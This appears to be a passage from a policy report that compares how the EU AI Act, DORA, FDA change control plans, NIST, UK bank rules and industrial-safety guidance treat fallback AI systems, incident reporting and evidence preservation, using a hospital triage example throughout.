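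CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office is still developing guidelines on substantial modification. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk would treat several connected AI systems as one if their joint output influences a decision about a person. A built-in fallback would probably count as part of the same system, even though it replaces the main model's output rather than adding to it.

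A deployer that arranges its own fallback may take on the provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that this can happen when an organisation substantially modifies a high-risk system or uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, if the hospital's sorter failed and staff pasted patients' messages into an ordinary chatbot to rank them by urgency, the hospital might become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which it could not complete overnight.

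The Act may not cover simpler substitutes. Its definition of an AI system requires software that infers how to produce its outputs, so keyword rules written entirely by people probably don't qualify. Nurses who take over the work don't either. The hospital could therefore avoid legal work by using keyword rules instead of the small model, but this would do more harm, because the rules miss far more urgent messages in a day-long outage.

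A backup AI could face stricter rules than the system it replaces. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrows the term "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. That definition covers a backup AI that takes over to bring a machine to a safe stop, but not an AI that only makes the machine more efficient.

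### Switching quickly and keeping the evidence

Operators want to replace a dangerous system within minutes, while investigators want to examine it as it was during the incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act addresses this conflict for *serious incidents*, which include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

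The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people across several countries. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action, but it may not begin an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

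Read literally, this provision restricts investigations but not emergency repairs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets it more broadly, as requiring notice before any change that could harm the authorities' assessment. The factors it lists include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. A fallback often involves a configuration change, and a rollback almost always does.

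Suppose a nurse finds that the main model marked a message about chest pain as not urgent, and the patient is now in intensive care. The hospital should stop using the model at once. It can send new messages to the small model and leave the main model's version, instructions and logs unchanged for investigators to examine.

The draft guidance gives the hospital 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the hospital, which then also has to be careful about altering the model. A provider that wants to repair the model must inform the authorities first, but it doesn't have to wait for permission, and Article 73 lets it send an incomplete report. A short notice that takes an hour to write could therefore remove most of the conflict.

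The conflict is sharper when the operator can't redirect traffic and has to change the system to stop the harm. The literal reading is better here, because Article 20 requires immediate correction and it would be strange if Article 73 made a provider leave patients in danger until it had reported the incident. The provider should still copy what it can before making the change.

When staff switch to a fallback, they usually don't know that a serious incident has happened. For example, they might see odd results, roll back the software, and learn two days later that a patient was harmed. By then the evidence may be gone, so every switch has to preserve it automatically.

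| Emergency step | What investigators may lose | Safer way |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | The faulty version and its settings | Start the earlier version beside the faulty one |
| Restart the machines | Whatever was only in memory | Take one machine out of service and leave it running |
| Edit the model's standing instructions | The wording that caused the error | Save every version with the time of the change |
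| Reduce logging to save capacity | The order of events | Cut optional features first |

A hospital that rents its model can keep each request and answer, the settings, and the version name the supplier reported. It can also ask the supplier to preserve that version, since it can't copy the model itself.

A fallback may also lead to a reportable incident even if the main system never gave a wrong answer. The draft guidance lists temporary downtime as an example of an incident or malfunction, and it includes indirect harm that would not have happened without the incident or malfunction. If the sorter goes offline, the hospital falls back to keyword rules, and a patient dies because nurses ran out of time to read her message, the outage is arguably an indirect cause of her death. The guidance excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, so the provider might argue that the hospital chose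 a poor substitute.

If an AI system is a medical device, its provider reports harm to health under medical-device rules and uses the AI Act's Article 73 report only for violations of fundamental rights. The draft guidance on Article 73 also excludes AI built into vehicles and aircraft, which have their own regimes.

### When the EU duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, Articles 14, 15 and 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as machinery and lifts. Standards on how providers can comply may also come late. In May 2026, three were open for public comment in draft and most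 of the others were still in preparation, according to Data Protection Report.

It is less clear when incident reporting starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two postponed dates. The amended wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays the first three sections of Chapter III but not Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, so under the text Article 73 already applies. Latvijas Banka's dates are still more sensible, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and until those rules apply, providers probably have no high-risk systems to report on.

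### NIST's advice

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from other companies. It also recommends that organisations assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that doesn't perform as intended.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) advises organisations to establish procedures for testing "rollover and fallback technologies" and managing their risks, and notes that the fallback may be manual processing. It also suggests regularly rehearsing incident plans for systems supplied by other companies. The profile comes closer than the EU AI Act to calling for the evidence a fallback needs, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark for the tests.

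### Could the FDA approve a substitute in advance?

US medical-device law lets a maker submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a new device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new submission. In its final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

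The FDA wrote this mainly for planned updates, such as retraining a model on new data, but it doesn't seem to rule out a substitute model, provided the maker names and tests it beforehand. Including the substitute in the original device is simpler. The FDA would then review the main model, the substitute and the switch between them, and using the fallback would not be a modification.

A change control plan would be more useful for replacing the substitute later. Suppose the FDA regulates the hospital's sorter as a device. Its maker could propose to replace the small model once a year, provided each new version passes the same test on urgent messages and falls no more than a fixed margin below the original standard. If a version failed, the maker would keep the old one. Comparing each version with the original standard would also prevent biocreep.

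The plan could not cover "whichever model is available", because the FDA would have nothing specific to assess. It also could not allow a model that flags messages to start answering them, since that would change the device's use. Only the maker can submit a plan, so a hospital that improvises with another company's model is not protected by it.

### Banks and their suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) imposes the strongest general duty to prepare for a supplier's failure. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information technology in general, which would normally include an AI model that a bank rents over the internet.

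Article 28 of DORA requires a firm to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming the quality of its service to customers. It has to identify alternatives, write a transition plan, and test and review the plan periodically. The strategy must cover deteriorating quality as well as complete failure, so it should include the case where a model still answers but its answers have become worse.

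Because leaving a supplier may take months and customers notice an outage within minutes, DORA also requires continuity plans, which firms must test at least once a year. For all but the smallest firms, the tests must include cyberattack scenarios and switches to backup capacity. A firm's management body must approve the continuity policy. Before signing a contract for a critical function, the firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the contract would make the firm too dependent on closely connected suppliers. To apply this to a second model provider, a bank would ask which company that provider rents its computers from.

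DORA is weak on AI because a bank can pass a continuity test by showing that its backup responds in time. The law protects service quality in general terms, but it has no specific test of whether a substitute model gives more wrong answers, for example about a disputed payment.

Banks also receive guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance telling banks to have contingency plans in case a supplier's model became unavailable. In April 2026, US banking agencies replaced it with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks must still manage the risks of these systems under their ordinary duties, but the guidance most likely to cover substitute models in detail no longer applies to the language models they are now adopting.

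Under model-risk principles that took effect in May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to have procedures for models that underperform, such as adjusting the output or restricting use. Separate rules on operational resilience are binding and require a bank to set an *impact tolerance* for each important service. This is the most disruption the bank can accept, usually including a length of time. The bank must then test whether it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The tolerance resembles the hospital's limit of one extra missed message, but a bank could measure only hours offline and ignore wrong answers.

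### Factories and power stations

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a press when a hand is in the way. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), an international technical report, covers AI in such systems. It describes several runtime-assurance designs, including a switch to a backup that doesn't use AI. The report is meant to inform engineers and contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with a separate part for requirements. A company would have to follow it only if a law, customer or certifier demanded it.

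In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control at sites such as power stations and water works. They advise operators to build fail-safe mechanisms so that an AI failure doesn't disrupt critical operations, and to include AI failures in existing safety and incident plans. They also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI is down. They advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these plants. An operator that follows this advice avoids the hardest fallback problem because its safety functions don't depend on a language model.

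### The texts compared

| Text | Force | Must there be a fallback? | Must anyone test it? | Must anyone approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, backup is one way to achieve resilience | Only as part of the whole system | Not separately; many providers assess their own systems |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Advises contingency processes for suppliers' systems | No specific fallback test | No |
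| NIST generative AI profile | Voluntary | Advises managing fallback risks | Advises it | No |
| FDA change control plan | Optional for makers, who must keep to an authorised plan | No | Yes, for each listed change | Yes, the FDA |
| DORA | Binding | Yes, for critical or important functions | Yes, continuity plans at least yearly | The firm's management approves the continuity policy |
| US bank model guidance | Advisory | The 2011 text advised plans for suppliers' models; the 2026 text leaves out generative AI | No specific fallback test | No outside approval |
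| UK bank model principles | Supervisory expectation | Expects measures for underperforming models | Expects validation of models in general | The bank's own governance |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative | No, describes designs | No | No |
| CISA and partners | Advisory | Advises fail-safe mechanisms | Advises testing in general | No |

None of these texts limits how much worse an AI substitute may be than the main system, or how long it may run. Organisations choose any limits themselves. A British bank sets its own impact tolerance, and a device maker proposes its own pass mark, which the FDA can reject. A law could not sensibly set one figure for both parking questions and prescriptions, but it could require operators to write down a figure for each function, as airlines do with repair deadlines, and to show how they arrived at it.

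The texts also don't specify how many trials are enough or how closely the test cases must resemble an incident. A bank could satisfy DORA's yearly test requirement with ordinary requests when traffic is low, as long as the scenario on paper was severe. None of the texts requires an operator to tell users that a weaker substitute is answering. The AI Act requires many providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, but not to say which model it is or whether it is the usual one.

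Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. A provider could currently declare the accuracy of its main model and omit that of the built-in substitute. Regulators may be able to close this gap without a new law. If the Commission's guidelines required a separate figure for each mode, hospitals could compare the accuracy of fallbacks before buying.
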